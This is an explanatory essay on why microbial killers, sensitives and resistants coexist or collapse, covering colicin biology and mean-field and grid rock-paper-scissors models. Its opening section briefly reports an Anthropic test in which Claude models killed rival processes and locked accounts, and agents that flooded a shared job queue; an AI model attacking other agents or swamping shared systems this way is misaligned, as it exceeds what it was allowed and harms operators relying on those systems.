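# When populations of AI agents that can destroy one another can still coexist stably

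## What it means for agents that can destroy one another to coexist

Colicins, the best-studied weapons in the microbial world, are protein toxins that some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* release. They kill related strains that lack the matching protection. In nature, competing strains mostly coexist, meaning that several of them persist in the same place. This is puzzling because a strain that can kill others and take their food would be expected to do so until it was the only one left.

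About half of the *E. coli* in human faeces makes a colicin or a microcin, a smaller toxin of the same general kind. The figure in *Microcin determinants are associated with B2 phylogroup of human fecal Escherichia coli* is 54%, against 38% in an earlier survey covering fewer toxins. Sharp and Foster (2025), in *Bacterial warfare is associated with virulence and antimicrobial resistance*, found toxin genes in only 23.4% of 2,601 complete genomes, though their collection leans towards a lineage that seldom has them. On any of these counts, armed and unarmed strains are both common. Riley (2011), in *Bacteriocin-Mediated Competitive Interactions of Bacterial Populations and Communities*, puts killers at 10 to 50% of natural *E. coli* and resistant strains at 50 to 90%, with a small population of sensitive cells besides. That makes the puzzle worse, because it is hard to see why a strain would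 keep an expensive weapon when so few targets remain. (Surveys pool strains from many hosts, so they are evidence that the types persist in the species at large, and weaker evidence that any single gut holds all of them for long.)

The same question arises for computer programs that can destroy one another, but "destroy" means something different for them. When a bacterium dies, it frees food and space for its neighbors. A software agent, a program that pursues a task with some independence, stops acting when a rival ends its running process, deletes its files or revokes its access to the machine. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models did some of this to one another, killing rival processes on a loop and locking accounts. Much of this damage, unlike death, is reversible, because anyone with the right permissions can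 restart a process or unlock an account. A software agent therefore counts as destroyed when it can no longer act unless somebody else restores it.

### How a colicin kills, and what it costs

A killer strain carries a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. Three of its genes matter for fighting: one codes for the toxin, one for an immunity protein that neutralises that particular toxin, and one for a lysis protein that lets the toxin out of the cell. *Colicin Biology* (Cascales, Buchanan and colleagues, 2007) describes the sequence of events.

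Most of the time, a repressor protein called LexA binds to the plasmid and blocks the toxin and lysis genes. The immunity gene has a separate switch that stays on, so the cell always has protection against the toxin. When something damages the cell's DNA, an emergency programme called the SOS response removes LexA. Toxin then builds up for 60 to 90 minutes, to about 1,000 times its earlier level. The lysis protein builds up alongside it and makes the cell envelope leak, which kills the cell even though it is immune to the toxin.

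So an attacking cell dies, and most cells in a killer strain are not attacking. A 1959 estimate put the share of cells producing colicin E2 at 0.1% under ordinary conditions and 50% after ultraviolet light. A more recent count, using a fluorescent label, put the share for colicin K at 3% in starving cultures. *Salmonella* also makes colicins, and *Reporters for Single-Cell Analysis of Colicin Ib Expression in Salmonella enterica* describes this as a division of labour in which a few cells die releasing toxin and their immune sister cells take over the space. But most colicins encoded on large plasmids lack a lysis gene, and making them does not kill the cell.

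Once outside, the toxin drifts until it meets a surface receptor that another cell uses to import nutrients. All nine colicins of the E family, for example, enter through BtuB, the importer of vitamin B12. Inside the target cell, colicin E1 punches pores in the inner membrane, E2 cuts up DNA, and E3 disables the machinery that makes proteins. The pattern of deaths fits a model in which one successful hit is enough to kill a cell.

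A target can escape by altering or losing the receptor. *Shigella sonnei utilises colicins during inter-bacterial competition* shows that fluid from *Shigella* cultures killed ordinary *E. coli* but not a strain without the gene for the receptor BtuB. Resistance of some kind can also appear quickly. In *Escherichia coli Bacteriocins*, Budič, Rijavec and colleagues (2011) treated broth cultures with single colicins and saw resistance after nine hours.

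A bacterium can also protect itself by picking up the immunity gene without the toxin gene. Sharp and Foster found 243 plasmids with such "orphan" immunity genes, and 136 of them belong to plasmid families in which no member carries a toxin. This is decent evidence that colicin attacks happen often enough in nature to make protection worth having, because if orphans were only left over from plasmids that had lost their toxin genes, they should be found in families where other members still carry the toxin.

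Both weapon and resistance slow growth. A killer strain has to copy the plasmid, make the toxin and lose the cells that release it. A resistant cell with a damaged receptor takes up less of a nutrient. Riley notes that models usually assume resistance slows growth, but less than the weapon does. The result is cyclic dominance, as in rock-paper-scissors: killers poison sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow killers. The cycle depends on these differences in growth. If an immunity gene provided resistance while barely slowing growth, sensitive cells would no longer outgrow resistant ones, and the cycle would break.

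### Three ways for coexistence to end

Coexistence here requires that all types persist over the period studied and that a type that becomes rare tends to recover. The length of that period can change the conclusion. In *Persistence of colicinogenic Escherichia coli in the mouse gastrointestinal tract*, Gillor, Giladi and Riley (2009) followed six colicin-producing strains and unarmed controls in mice for 112 days. Their densities differed little at first, but later the controls plummeted while the colicin producers stayed much higher. Stopping early would have made colicins seem nearly irrelevant.

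Collapse is the loss of coexistence. It can happen by takeover, in which one type eliminates all the others. When researchers grew killer, sensitive and resistant *E. coli* together in a mixed flask, the resistant strain took over. Collapse can also happen without an enemy, when a lethal trigger reaches every agent at once and they all die. Cascales and colleagues describe how the drug mitomycin C, which damages DNA, can switch on the lysis gene throughout a colicin-producing culture and kill the whole culture.

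The remaining possibility is that the agents survive but ruin what they were fighting over. In Anthropic's test, one Claude model's reasoning included the risk of an "infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable", in which repeated overwriting would leave the live server useless to everyone. In one run of a separate Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a job queue of limited capacity sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Those agents were not attacking one another, but the run gives an idea of what a ruined shared resource looks like, with every agent still running and almost no work getting done.

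### Four meanings of "stable"

"Stable" has at least four meanings for a mixture of types, and a mixture can be stable in one sense but unstable in another.

In the most familiar sense, agents coexist stably when their numbers return to an equilibrium after a disturbance. *Strain displacement in microbiomes via ecological competition* (Bakkeren, Piskovsky and colleagues, 2025) models two strains that compete for one nutrient, while each also has a private nutrient that the other cannot eat. Without toxins, their numbers settle at fixed levels, because a strain that overshoots depletes its private nutrient, grows more slowly and declines. But if one strain has a strong enough toxin, the other disappears.

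Endless neutral cycling is a weaker form of coexistence. In *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006) studied three types in which A replaces B, B replaces C and C replaces A. If the three replacement rates are equal, the equations keep the product of the types' population shares, *a* × *b* × *c*, constant. For example, a population with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has a product of 1/32 and cycles forever through states with that same product. A small disturbance moves the population to a different cycle, and it does not return to the original one. The equations predict that all three types survive forever, but in a finite population, chance encounters gradually change the product until one type dies out.

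How long that takes depends on the kind of stability. *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010) gives a classification by the average time to extinction, *T*, in a population of *N* individuals:

- with a real pull back towards coexistence, *T* grows like *e*^*N*;
- with neutral cycling, *T* grows like a power of *N*;
- with an unstable balance, *T* grows like log *N*.

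Increasing the population from 1,000 to 10,000 individuals makes the logarithmic time a third longer and, if the power is one, the power-law time ten times as long. The exponential time is already longer than any practical time horizon at 1,000 individuals.

To judge coexistence, ecologists rely most on invasion when rare, the ability of a few individuals of one type to increase in a population of another. They measure it with the invasion growth rate, which is the newcomer's average growth per individual while it is still too scarce to affect other individuals. Two competitors coexist if each has a positive invasion growth rate when the other is established.

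Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022) point out in *Permanence via invasion graphs* that the rule fails when three types form a cycle. Every single-type population can be invaded, since each type is beaten by another, but the signs of the growth rates no longer determine whether all three types coexist. Suppose A is common. C, which beats A, grows from rarity, while B, which A beats, shrinks. Once C is common, B grows and A shrinks. If rare types shrink faster than they grow, each turn of the cycle leaves the next type rarer than it was the time before.

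With three types, the test is whether the product of the three growth rates exceeds the product of the three rates of decline. If every growth rate is 1 per day and every rate of decline is 2, the products are 1 and 8, and the swings widen until some type is down to its last individual. If the products are equal, as they always are in the model of Reichenbach and colleagues, the cycle is neutral. Hofbauer and Schreiber set a stricter condition, which they call permanence. It requires that, from any start with all types present, the numbers eventually stay above a fixed floor. Neutral cycles fail this condition too, because a cycle that starts near zero keeps returning there.

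Killers invade poorly when they are rare. Bakkeren and colleagues let a resident strain of *E. coli* grow for eight hours, then added a few invaders that either did or did not produce the toxin colicin E2. When the two strains ate the same food, the invader failed either way. When only the invader could eat the sugar alcohol sorbitol, it established itself either way, but displaced the resident only if it produced the toxin. Their explanation is that a few killers release too little toxin to matter, while still bearing the full burden of producing it. In their model, killers can win even without a food source of their own if enough of them are present at the start. The system is then bistable, meaning that the starting numbers determine which of two possible end states it reaches.

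The finding seems to conflict with Riley's account, in which killers can increase when rare on a surface such as an agar plate, because a colony gets the food that its own toxin frees. Bakkeren and colleagues claim that their result also holds in structured habitats. The disagreement may be partly about what "rare" means. A single colony is rare across the whole dish but very dense where it sits, whereas the theorem concerns invaders so sparse that their toxin has almost no effect. This difference would explain most of the disagreement, though probably not all of it.

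The last sense is resistance to new mutants. The other three assume a fixed set of types, but evolution can add new ones. Riley describes a plate seeded with 24 droplets of two killer strains, each sensitive to the other's colicin. By day five the strains had spread into lawns separated by empty strips where neither could grow. By day seven, cells resistant to both colicins had moved into the strips. The numbers of the two killers barely changed throughout, so the pair was stable by population count even though a new type had invaded.

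Killers can also evolve to become less deadly without any pressure from rivals. When researchers grew a colicin-producing strain alone for 253 generations, it evolved weaker killing and faster growth, as one would expect when there are no competitors to kill. A strain that kills at full strength but has no competitors is therefore not what game theorists call evolutionarily stable, because rare mutants can spread in it.

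### Mixed populations and local ones

Models of coexistence fall into two kinds, which differ in who meets whom. In a well-mixed population, every individual is equally likely to meet every other, as in a shaken flask. Reichenbach and colleagues model this as an urn from which two individuals are drawn at random, the loser is replaced with a copy of the winner, and both are put back before the next draw. When the population is very large, the randomness of the draws averages out, and ordinary equations for the share of each type are enough. These equations don't include position, so a killer's victim could be anywhere, and so could whoever benefits from the death.

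The alternative is a lattice model, a simulation on a grid. Each site is empty or holds one individual, and its state changes according to its neighbours. A sensitive cell next to several killers will probably die, and a neighbour's offspring will then fill the gap. Individuals fight, compete and reproduce only among those close by, so a type can be winning in one corner and losing in another, even though its disadvantages are the same in both. Equations that track only each type's overall share cannot represent this.

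The grid is more realistic for most microbes. *Spatial structure* (Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues, 2026) reviews measurements of how far microbial interactions reach. Glucose spreads about 60 micrometres through water in a second, but hungry cells absorb nutrients so quickly that exchanges between cells often extend only a few cell lengths. The estimated range in soil is about 20 micrometres. A bacterium in a population of millions may therefore interact with only a small number of neighbours.

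Real populations fall somewhere between the urn and the grid, depending on mobility, which is how far individuals move in one generation relative to the size of the whole system. If individuals on a grid swap places often enough, neighbourhoods no longer persist and the grid behaves like the flask.

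## Why fights in a fully mixed population end with one survivor

A well-mixed flask is the easiest setting to analyse, because it needs only equations for the share of each type. Ecologists call these mean-field equations. Durrett and Levin (1997), in *Allelopathy in Spatially Distributed Populations*, wrote them for colicin producers and sensitive cells that compete for room, and then added a third type. (Allelopathy means harming competitors with chemicals.)

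### Two types and a tipping point

Suppose killers occupy a share *c* of the available space and sensitives a share *s*, which leaves an empty share *e* = 1 − *c* − *s*. New cells can settle only in empty space, and each type fills it in proportion to its abundance. Killers die at a fixed rate, D_C. Sensitives have a lower natural death rate, D_S, because they do not pay for the weapon, but the toxin adds *t* × *c* to it. With time scaled so that the birth rate is 1, the equations are:

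- rate of change of killers = *c* × (*e* − D_C)
- rate of change of sensitives = *s* × (*e* − D_S − *t* × *c*)

So a type grows as long as the empty share is larger than its death rate.

In Durrett and Levin's main example, dividing each type's rates by its birth rate gives D_C = 1/3, D_S = 1/4 and *t* = 3/4. Sensitives on their own spread until the empty share falls to 1/4. If a few killers then arrive, too few for their toxin to matter, their growth rate is 1/4 − 1/3 = −1/12, so they die out. Killers on their own spread until the empty share falls to 1/3 and they hold the other 2/3. If a few sensitives then arrive, their growth rate is 1/3 − 1/4 − (3/4 × 2/3) = −5/12, so they die out faster. Neither type can invade when rare, so the system is bistable.

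Both types hold steady in one mixture. Killers hold steady when *e* = 1/3, and sensitives when *e* = 1/4 + 3/4 × *c*. Together these conditions give *c* = 1/9, which leaves 5/9 of the space for sensitives. This mixture is a tipping point, so it does not last. Subtracting one growth rate from the other shows that killers outgrow sensitives whenever *c* is above 1/9 and sensitives outgrow killers whenever it is below, so a small excess of killers leads to a larger one.

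In general, the killer density at the tipping point is (D_C − D_S) / *t*, the extra death rate from carrying the weapon divided by the toxin's strength. A stronger toxin lowers this threshold, but it reaches zero only if carrying the weapon doesn't raise the killers' death rate. With these values of D_S and *t*, if D_C were above 4/7, killers would be too sparse even on their own to keep sensitives out, and sensitives would win from any starting mix.

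The outcome also depends on how much of the flask is empty. If killers and sensitives each hold 5% of the space and the rest is empty, the killers start below 1/9 but still win, because both types have room to multiply and the killers pass 1/9 before the sensitives gain much of a lead. The border between the two outcomes is a curve through the tipping point, so no single starting density of killers decides every case.

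### Why an expensive weapon fails when few carry it

Rare killers are at a disadvantage in a mixed population, partly because their toxin is diluted. If killers hold a thousandth of the space, their toxin raises the death rate of sensitives only from 0.25 to 0.25075, while each killer's own death rate is still higher by the full 1/12. Killers also gain little from the deaths they cause. *Temperate Bacterial Viruses as Double-Edged Swords in Bacterial Warfare* points out that in a mixed habitat the resources a victim leaves behind are equally available to everyone. When killers are rare, most of those resources go to sensitives.

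The same arithmetic applies to yeasts that poison their relatives. *Antagonism between killer yeast strains as an experimental model for biological nucleation dynamics* fits well-mixed cultures with an equation in which the killers' frequency *f* grows in proportion to *f*² × (1 − *f*). When killers drop from 10% of the population to 1%, their gain from killing falls about ninetyfold. The equation has no term for the burden of making the toxin. If it had one, the total burden would fall only about tenfold, in line with the number of killers, so at some low frequency it would exceed the gain.

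Experiments broadly agree. *The effects of spatial structure, frequency dependence and resistance evolution on the dynamics of toxin-mediated microbial invasions* summarises Chao and Levin's finding that toxin-producing *E. coli* could invade sensitive cells on agar plates from a starting frequency of 0.001, but needed about 0.1 in shaken broth. The worked example uses invented numbers, but its tipping point, where killers are one sixth of all cells, is fairly close to the broth result.

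In *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions in Escherichia coli Populations*, however, strains that produced a lot of colicin beat sensitive strains in well-mixed cultures even when they started out rare. This may not contradict the theory, because the threshold falls as the toxin gets stronger, and a strain with a powerful enough toxin could have a threshold below the lowest frequency the researchers tried. A fresh culture also starts out mostly empty, which helps killers for the reason given above. Still, the claim that rare killers fail applies only below a certain frequency, which depends on the strain.

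### Adding a resistant type

Now add resistants, with a death rate D_R of 10/32, which is between the other two. Each type can now displace one of the others:

- A population of killers leaves 1/3 of the space empty, so a few resistants grow at 1/3 − 10/32 = 1/48 and take over.
- A population of resistants leaves 10/32 empty, so a few sensitives grow at 10/32 − 1/4 = 1/16 and take over.
- Killers take over a population of sensitives if they start above the tipping point.

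This looks like rock-paper-scissors, but the last step needs a head start and the other two do not.

The three types also cannot all hold steady in any mixture, as Aristotelous and Durrett (2013) prove in *Chemical mediated competition*. Killers hold steady only if *e* is 1/3, and resistants only if *e* is 10/32. The flask has only one value of *e* at a time, so at least one of these two types must be growing or shrinking.

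In the same two equations, the growth rate of resistants always exceeds that of killers by 1/48, because both share the same empty space and toxin harms neither. The ratio of resistants to killers therefore doubles about every 33 units of time, regardless of how many sensitives there are or how fast they are dying. Killing sensitives only makes more room, which resistants fill slightly faster than killers do. Bisesi, Chacón and colleagues (2025), in *Selection for toxin production in spatially structured environments increases with growth rate*, call such resistants cheaters because they benefit from the toxin without the burden of making it. Cheaters can also arise from killers. *Toxin production spontaneously becomes regulated by local cell density in evolving bacterial populations* gives the example of a killer cell that loses toxin production through a mutation and remains resistant.

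So the killers lose, but which of the other two types survives can depend on the size of the population. As the killers disappear, so does their toxin, and the sensitives regain their advantage of 1/16 over the resistants. In the equations, where a population can shrink to any fraction of a cell, the sensitives always recover and end up alone, because the killers are by then too rare to come back. But if each type starts with a quarter of the space, the sensitives fall below 0.1% of it after a little over 60 units of time. In a population with room for 1,000 cells, that is less than one cell, so the sensitives would probably go extinct and the resistants would survive.

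The flask experiment, which the resistants won, fits this. After a week, killers and sensitives had both fallen below the level the researchers could detect. A few sensitives may have remained, and they might have recovered with more time.

Durrett and Levin's own third type is a cheater that still makes a little toxin, enough to keep out a few sensitives. Their equations then have two possible end states, all cheaters or all sensitives, and the starting numbers decide which one the population reaches. The strong killers do not win in either case. (When the same three types fight only with their neighbours on a grid, they coexist.)

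### Rock-paper-scissors as a game

In the model above, a rare killer gets almost nothing from killing. Some attackers do better than this. An attacker that kills on contact and moves into its victim's place gains from each fight, however rare its type is. Game theory has a standard way to describe such fights, the replicator equation. It gives each type a payoff, which is its average result against opponents drawn at random from the population, and it has the type grow or shrink according to how that payoff compares with everyone else's:

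rate of change of a type's frequency = frequency × (its payoff − average payoff in the population)

*Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (Claussen and Traulsen, 2008) applies this to a symmetrical rock-paper-scissors game in which a win adds 1 to a player's payoff, a tie adds nothing and a loss subtracts *L*. If the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors are *x*, *y* and *z*, rock's payoff is *z* − *L* × *y*, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. The other two payoffs follow the same pattern.

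The useful quantity is again the product of the three frequencies, which is largest (1/27) when the types are equally common and zero when any of them is extinct. Its relative growth rate is the sum of the three types' relative growth rates, which works out as

(1 − *L*) × [1 − 3 × (*xy* + *yz* + *zx*)].

The expression in square brackets is zero when the three types are equally common and positive in every other mixture. So the sign of 1 − *L* decides what happens:

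- If *L* = 1, a win gains exactly what a loss costs. The product stays constant, and the population follows a neutral orbit.
- If *L* is less than 1, the product grows until the three types are equally common, and they coexist stably.
- If *L* is more than 1, the product shrinks. The population spirals outward, towards states in which one type has nearly everything.

The outward spiral speeds up. With *L* = 2 and frequencies of 50%, 25% and 25%, the product of the frequencies shrinks at a rate of about 6% per unit of time. With frequencies of 90%, 5% and 5%, the rate is 72%. Claussen and Traulsen's intuition is that when losses are large, the best policy is to avoid losing by belonging to the majority. When losses are small, winning occasionally matters more, which favours types whose victims are common.

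### Why destructive attack usually spirals outward

*Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014), a review of the field, distinguishes attacks that replace the victim from attacks that only remove it. With replacement, the winner's offspring takes the loser's place in a single step, so one type gains exactly what the other loses and the orbits are neutral. With removal, the loser leaves a gap that any type can fill. Any removal at all makes the balanced mixture unstable.

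Suppose that killers are a tenth of the population and one of them destroys a sensitive. In the model of *A trio of heteroclinic bifurcations arising from a model of spatially-extended Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2019), each type fills a vacancy with a probability proportional to its numbers. The sensitives have lost a member, but the killers have only a one in ten chance of filling the vacancy. Most of the benefit goes to types that did not take part in the fight. A toxin in a mixed flask works in much the same way, and this is why the victims' losses from a destructive attack are usually larger than the attackers' gains.

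Tomlinson's game of toxin producers seems at first to be a counterexample. Making toxin lowers fitness by 0.15, resistance lowers it by 0.1, and a killer gains 0.2 when it meets a sensitive. Aristotelous and Durrett show that killers, resistants and sensitives coexist stably if the harm from the toxin exceeds 0.2. With a harm of 0.25, for example, the population settles at 40% killers, 25% resistants and 35% sensitives.

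The explanation is in Tomlinson's table of payoffs, where killers harm one another as much as they harm sensitives. A type that poisons itself when it is common has a built-in brake. Colicin producers are immune to their own toxin, and taking the harm and the gain out of meetings between killers reverses the result. Aristotelous and Durrett's test for stability is to multiply the three winners' gains and compare the result with the product of the three losers' losses. For immune killers, the comparison is:

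| Contest | Winner's gain | Loser's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Killer against sensitive | 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 |
| Resistant against killer | 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sensitive against resistant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |

The population spirals outward because the losses are larger than the gains. The payoffs in the last two contests are only differences in running costs, which appear equally on both sides of this comparison and cancel. The mixture is therefore unstable if the victim of an attack loses more than the killer gains.

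Simulations near the border between the two cases can be unreliable. At a harm of 0.21, killers took over in Tomlinson's simulation, although the theorem requires stable coexistence there. Aristotelous and Durrett attribute this to the difficulty of solving the equations numerically so close to the neutral case, and *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) similarly warns about computing neutral orbits.

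Real populations probably include both kinds of cycle. Claussen and Traulsen cite the side-blotched lizard as one that spirals inward. Its orange-throated males hold large territories, yellow-throated males sneak in to mate with the females there, and blue-throated males each guard a single female successfully against the sneakers. These are contests for mates, in which the winner tends to gain what the loser gives up. Claussen and Traulsen put *E. coli* in the outward group because two of the three strains disappeared quickly from mixed cultures. They may be right, but quick extinction is weak evidence, because the colicin model with a tipping point also leads to it. In that model, rare killers cannot invade, so there is no complete cycle. Adding a few killers to a flask of sensitives would better distinguish the two explanations.

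### Longer and longer near-monopolies

The best-known model of the outward spiral is from 1975, by May and Leonard. Barendregt and Thomas (2021), in *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*, give its equations. For the first of three types, with population sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃, the equation is

rate of change of *n*₁ = *n*₁ × (1 − *n*₁ − α*n*₂ − β*n*₃),

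and the other two follow by rotating the labels. Here α measures how strongly the type suffers from the competitor it beats, and β how strongly it suffers from the competitor that beats it. A type on its own settles at a population of 1. If α + β = 2, the populations cycle with a fixed period. If α + β is more than 2 while α is less than 1, each cycle takes longer than the one before.

Szolnoki and colleagues' two kinds of attack, replacement and removal, can both be described in terms of α and β. If the rate of reproduction into empty space is 1, replacement lowers α and raises β by the same amount, so their sum stays at 2. Removal, which destroys without replacing, raises β alone and so pushes the sum above 2.

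Barendregt and Thomas simulate the case α = 0.8 and β = 1.3, which corresponds to replacement at a rate of 0.2 and removal at a rate of 0.1. A rare type then grows at a rate of 0.2 when the type it beats is dominant and shrinks at a rate of 0.3 when the type that beats it is dominant. Suppose scissors make up nearly the whole population for 20 units of time. Paper shrinks by a factor of about 400. Rock then displaces scissors, and paper starts to recover because it beats rock. But paper grows at only 0.2 after shrinking at 0.3, so it needs 30 units of time to return to its earlier level. Rock therefore dominates for 30 units, the next type for 45, and the one after that for 67.5. The losing type shrinks further each time, by a factor of about 8,000 in 30 units and more than 700,000 in 45.

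Mathematicians call this a heteroclinic cycle, a route from one unstable resting state to the next, where each state is a monopoly by one type. In the equations the rotation never ends, and no type reaches zero. May and Leonard called this behaviour biologically "nonsense", because animals come in whole numbers. They expected only one population to be left after a few cycles.

### How chance finishes the job

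In a finite population, the neutral case ends in extinction too. The reason is in the arithmetic of a single fight. Suppose there are *N* individuals, and A, B and C have frequencies *a*, *b* and *c*. When an A replaces a B, *a* rises by 1/*N* and *b* falls by 1/*N*, so the product *abc* changes by

*c* × (*b* − *a*) / *N* − *c* / *N*².

The first part adds up to zero over the three kinds of fight, weighted by how often each happens, so the product is constant in an infinite population. The second part is always negative, so each replacement lowers the product slightly on average, and nothing in the neutral case offsets this loss.

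The average product therefore shrinks at a rate of 3/*N*, as *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* also reports. One unit of time is how long an A surrounded entirely by Bs needs to replace one of them. The average product halves about every 0.23 × *N* units, or 230 units for a population of 1,000. Random fluctuations around this average are large, so some populations lose a type much sooner than others. The time to extinction is proportional to *N*. Late in the process, the chance that all three types are still present falls about twentyfold every *N* units.

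Once one type dies out, a second extinction soon follows. If A dies out, nothing limits B, and B eliminates C. Reichenbach and colleagues checked their account of this process against 10,000 simulated runs with populations of 100 to 1,000 individuals.

Inward spirals must overcome the same erosion, so they protect coexistence only in large enough populations. Claussen and Traulsen calculate the critical size for a process in which individuals compare payoffs in pairs and tend to copy the more successful one. It is 21 / (*w* × (1 − *L*)), where *w* is the strength of selection and *L* is the payoff lost in a defeat. If *w* is 0.5 and *L* is 0.8, the critical size is 210. In smaller populations, the average drift is towards extinction, even though the infinite-population equations predict stable coexistence.

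With outward spirals, a type becomes so rare that chance can easily eliminate it, and a larger population gives little protection. In the example with near-monopolies of 20, 30 and 45 units, a type that shrinks at a rate of 0.3 falls from a million individuals to one in 46 units, and from a thousand to one in 23. Squaring the population size therefore only doubles the time, which matches the logarithmic rule for unstable coexistence. Szolnoki and colleagues instead give a time proportional to *N* for this case, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation. Their result could hold if removal were so weak that types died out mainly through random drift, but the logarithmic rule is more plausible for strong attacks in large populations.

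Whether the last type survives forever depends on whether individuals can die of causes other than competition. Barendregt and Thomas compare two random versions of the May–Leonard model whose average equations are identical. In one, individuals die only through competition, and the last remaining type lives forever. In the other, individuals also die of natural causes, and they prove that the whole population eventually goes extinct. In a simulation with room for about 30 individuals per type, two types disappeared early and the third was gone before time 200. In a large population, though, the last type's extinction should take exponentially long, so "one survivor" is a fair description in practice.

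A mixed population can avoid this outcome if something keeps resupplying the losing types. Barendregt and Thomas show this in a model of three competing groups of nerve cells, where inactive cells occasionally switch on by themselves. The groups keep taking turns, none is lost for good, and the average cycle length stays finite. Szolnoki and colleagues describe a similar result for individuals that mutate into each of the other two types at a fixed rate. With reproduction at a rate of 1 and removal at 0.1, a mutation rate just above 0.005 is enough to keep all three types in a steady balance. Below that rate, the equations lead to a regular cycle instead of one that keeps getting longer.

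This condition is hard for bacteria to meet. Mutations in a particular gene are normally far rarer than one in 200 per generation, and a sensitive cell cannot become a killer by mutation alone because it has to acquire a whole plasmid. Migration from elsewhere could have the same effect as mutation, but then the population would no longer be confined to a single well-mixed flask.

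## How fighting only with neighbours keeps three rivals alive

In a shaken flask, the toxin spreads to every cell, and so does the food left by the cells it kills. On a surface, both tend to stay close to where they started. Chao and Levin tested this difference in 1981 by growing killer and sensitive *E. coli* together in liquid and in soft agar, a gel that holds each cell roughly where it lands.

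### Two types on a surface

Killers that were too rare to increase in the liquid could increase in the agar, where cells stay beside their offspring and form colonies. Toxin from a killer colony destroys the sensitive cells around it, so the killers get most of the food those cells would have eaten, even if theirs is the only killer colony on the plate.

The toxin is also less diluted on a grid than in a mixed flask. In the mixed-population example, the death rate was 1/3 for killers and 1/4 for sensitives, plus up to 3/4 from the toxin. When killers make up a thousandth of the cells in a flask, their toxin barely raises the sensitives' death rate. On a grid where each site has eight neighbours, a sensitive cell at the straight edge of a killer colony touches three killers, so its death rate is 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/8, or about 0.53. This is higher than the killers' rate of 1/3, however few killers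 there are elsewhere.

In *Allelopathy in Spatially Distributed Populations*, Durrett and Levin simulated a contest between killers and sensitives on a 100 by 100 grid where each cell interacts with its four nearest neighbours. They scattered killers over 1% of the sites and sensitives over 50%. In a mixed population, killers that start this rare die out. On the grid, they had formed separate clumps by time 300, although sensitives still held most of the space. By time 750 the clumps had grown and begun to merge, and by about time 2,000 the sensitives were gone.

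On the grid, a head start doesn't protect killers any more than it protected the sensitives. Durrett and Levin cut the toxin to a third of its strength and ran the contest again. In a mixed population, this weaker toxin still gives a tipping point where killers hold a third of the space, so established killers can keep out a few sensitives. On the grid, the sensitives took over even from a low starting density. Between the two toxin strengths, Durrett and Levin found no range where both types survive, only a critical value above which killers win and below which sensitives win.

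The starting numbers stop mattering because the fighting happens at borders. A cell at a border responds only to its few neighbours, and these are much the same whether its type holds 1% of the grid or 90%. The border therefore tends to move in the same direction everywhere, so the stronger type needs only a clump large enough to survive its first unlucky losses. Durrett and Levin conjecture that on an infinite grid the stronger type always wins if it starts with infinitely many members. They have not proved this for this model, but mathematicians have proved similar results for related ones.

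The critical strength depends on what the weapon costs. It is zero if killers reproduce as fast as sensitives, and it rises without limit as the killers' birth rate falls towards about 1.65 times their death rate. Below that, killers on this grid cannot sustain themselves even with no competitors. (In a mixed population, any birth rate above the death rate is enough. On a grid, offspring need an empty site next door, and their own relatives already occupy much of the neighbourhood.)

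On a uniform surface, local contact alone changes which type wins, but still only one survives. Sensitives tend to do better where food is scarce, so a mix of rich and poor patches might let two types persist. *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions* adds that killers lose some of their advantage when cells are sparse or when each strain grows in its own area, and that sensitives can then coexist with them or even win.

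### How a third type completes the cycle

In a well-mixed population, killers beat sensitives only if they start out common enough, so killers, sensitives and resistants don't form a true rock-paper-scissors cycle. On a grid, killers beat sensitives even when they start out rare, provided that their toxin is above the critical strength. Each pair of types then has a fixed winner, as a cycle requires.

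In Durrett and Levin's three-type simulation, each type beats one rival and loses to the other. The strong killers, sensitives and weakly toxic cheaters have birth rates of 3, 4 and 3.2, and the same death rate apart from deaths caused by the toxin. Strong killers beat sensitives. Sensitives beat cheaters, whose toxin is too weak to make up for their slower reproduction. Cheaters beat strong killers because both are immune and the cheaters reproduce faster.

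The simulation started with equal shares of the three types on a 200 by 200 grid and ran to time 50,000, long enough for more than ten cycles. After the early swings, no type fell below about 15 to 20% of the grid. If only two of these types had been present, one would have eliminated the other, so each pair coexists only because the third is there.

### The grid model as an algorithm

In 2002, a team from Stanford and Yale adapted this model to ordinary resistants, which make no toxin at all. They used the death rates from the mixed-population example as probabilities. The procedure is short:

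1. Take a grid of 250 by 250 sites and join its opposite edges, so that no site is at a border. Make each site a killer, a sensitive, a resistant or empty at random.
2. Pick one site at random.
3. If the site is empty, pick one of its eight neighbours at random and copy what is there. If that neighbour is empty too, nothing changes.
4. If the site holds a cell, kill it with a certain probability. This is 1/3 for a killer and 10/32 for a resistant. For a sensitive, it is 1/4 plus 3/4 times the share of its eight neighbours that are killers.
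5. Go back to step 2. After 62,500 picks, each site has had one turn on average, and the team counted this as one epoch.

When its turn comes, a sensitive cell dies a quarter of the time if no killers are nearby and always dies if eight surround it. There is no separate rule for growth, so the burdens of carrying the weapon and of being resistant appear only as higher death rates.

The simulation of a flask changed only the definition of a neighbourhood, from the eight surrounding sites to all the other sites on the grid. The offspring of any cell could then fill any vacant site, and each killer's toxin reached every sensitive cell. The sensitive cells soon died out, and the resistant cells then displaced the killers. With eight neighbours, all three types survived.

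### Why a local defeat is not a global one

On the grid with eight neighbours, the random starting mixture sorts itself into patches of a single type, because offspring land next to their parents. The patches then move. Along a straight border each cell touches three cells of the other type, so the death probabilities on the two sides are easy to compare:

| Border | Side that advances | Side that retreats |
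|---|---|---|
| Killers and sensitives | killers, 0.33 | sensitives, 0.53 |
| Sensitives and resistants | sensitives, 0.25 | resistants, 0.31 |
| Resistants and killers | resistants, 0.31 | killers, 0.33 |

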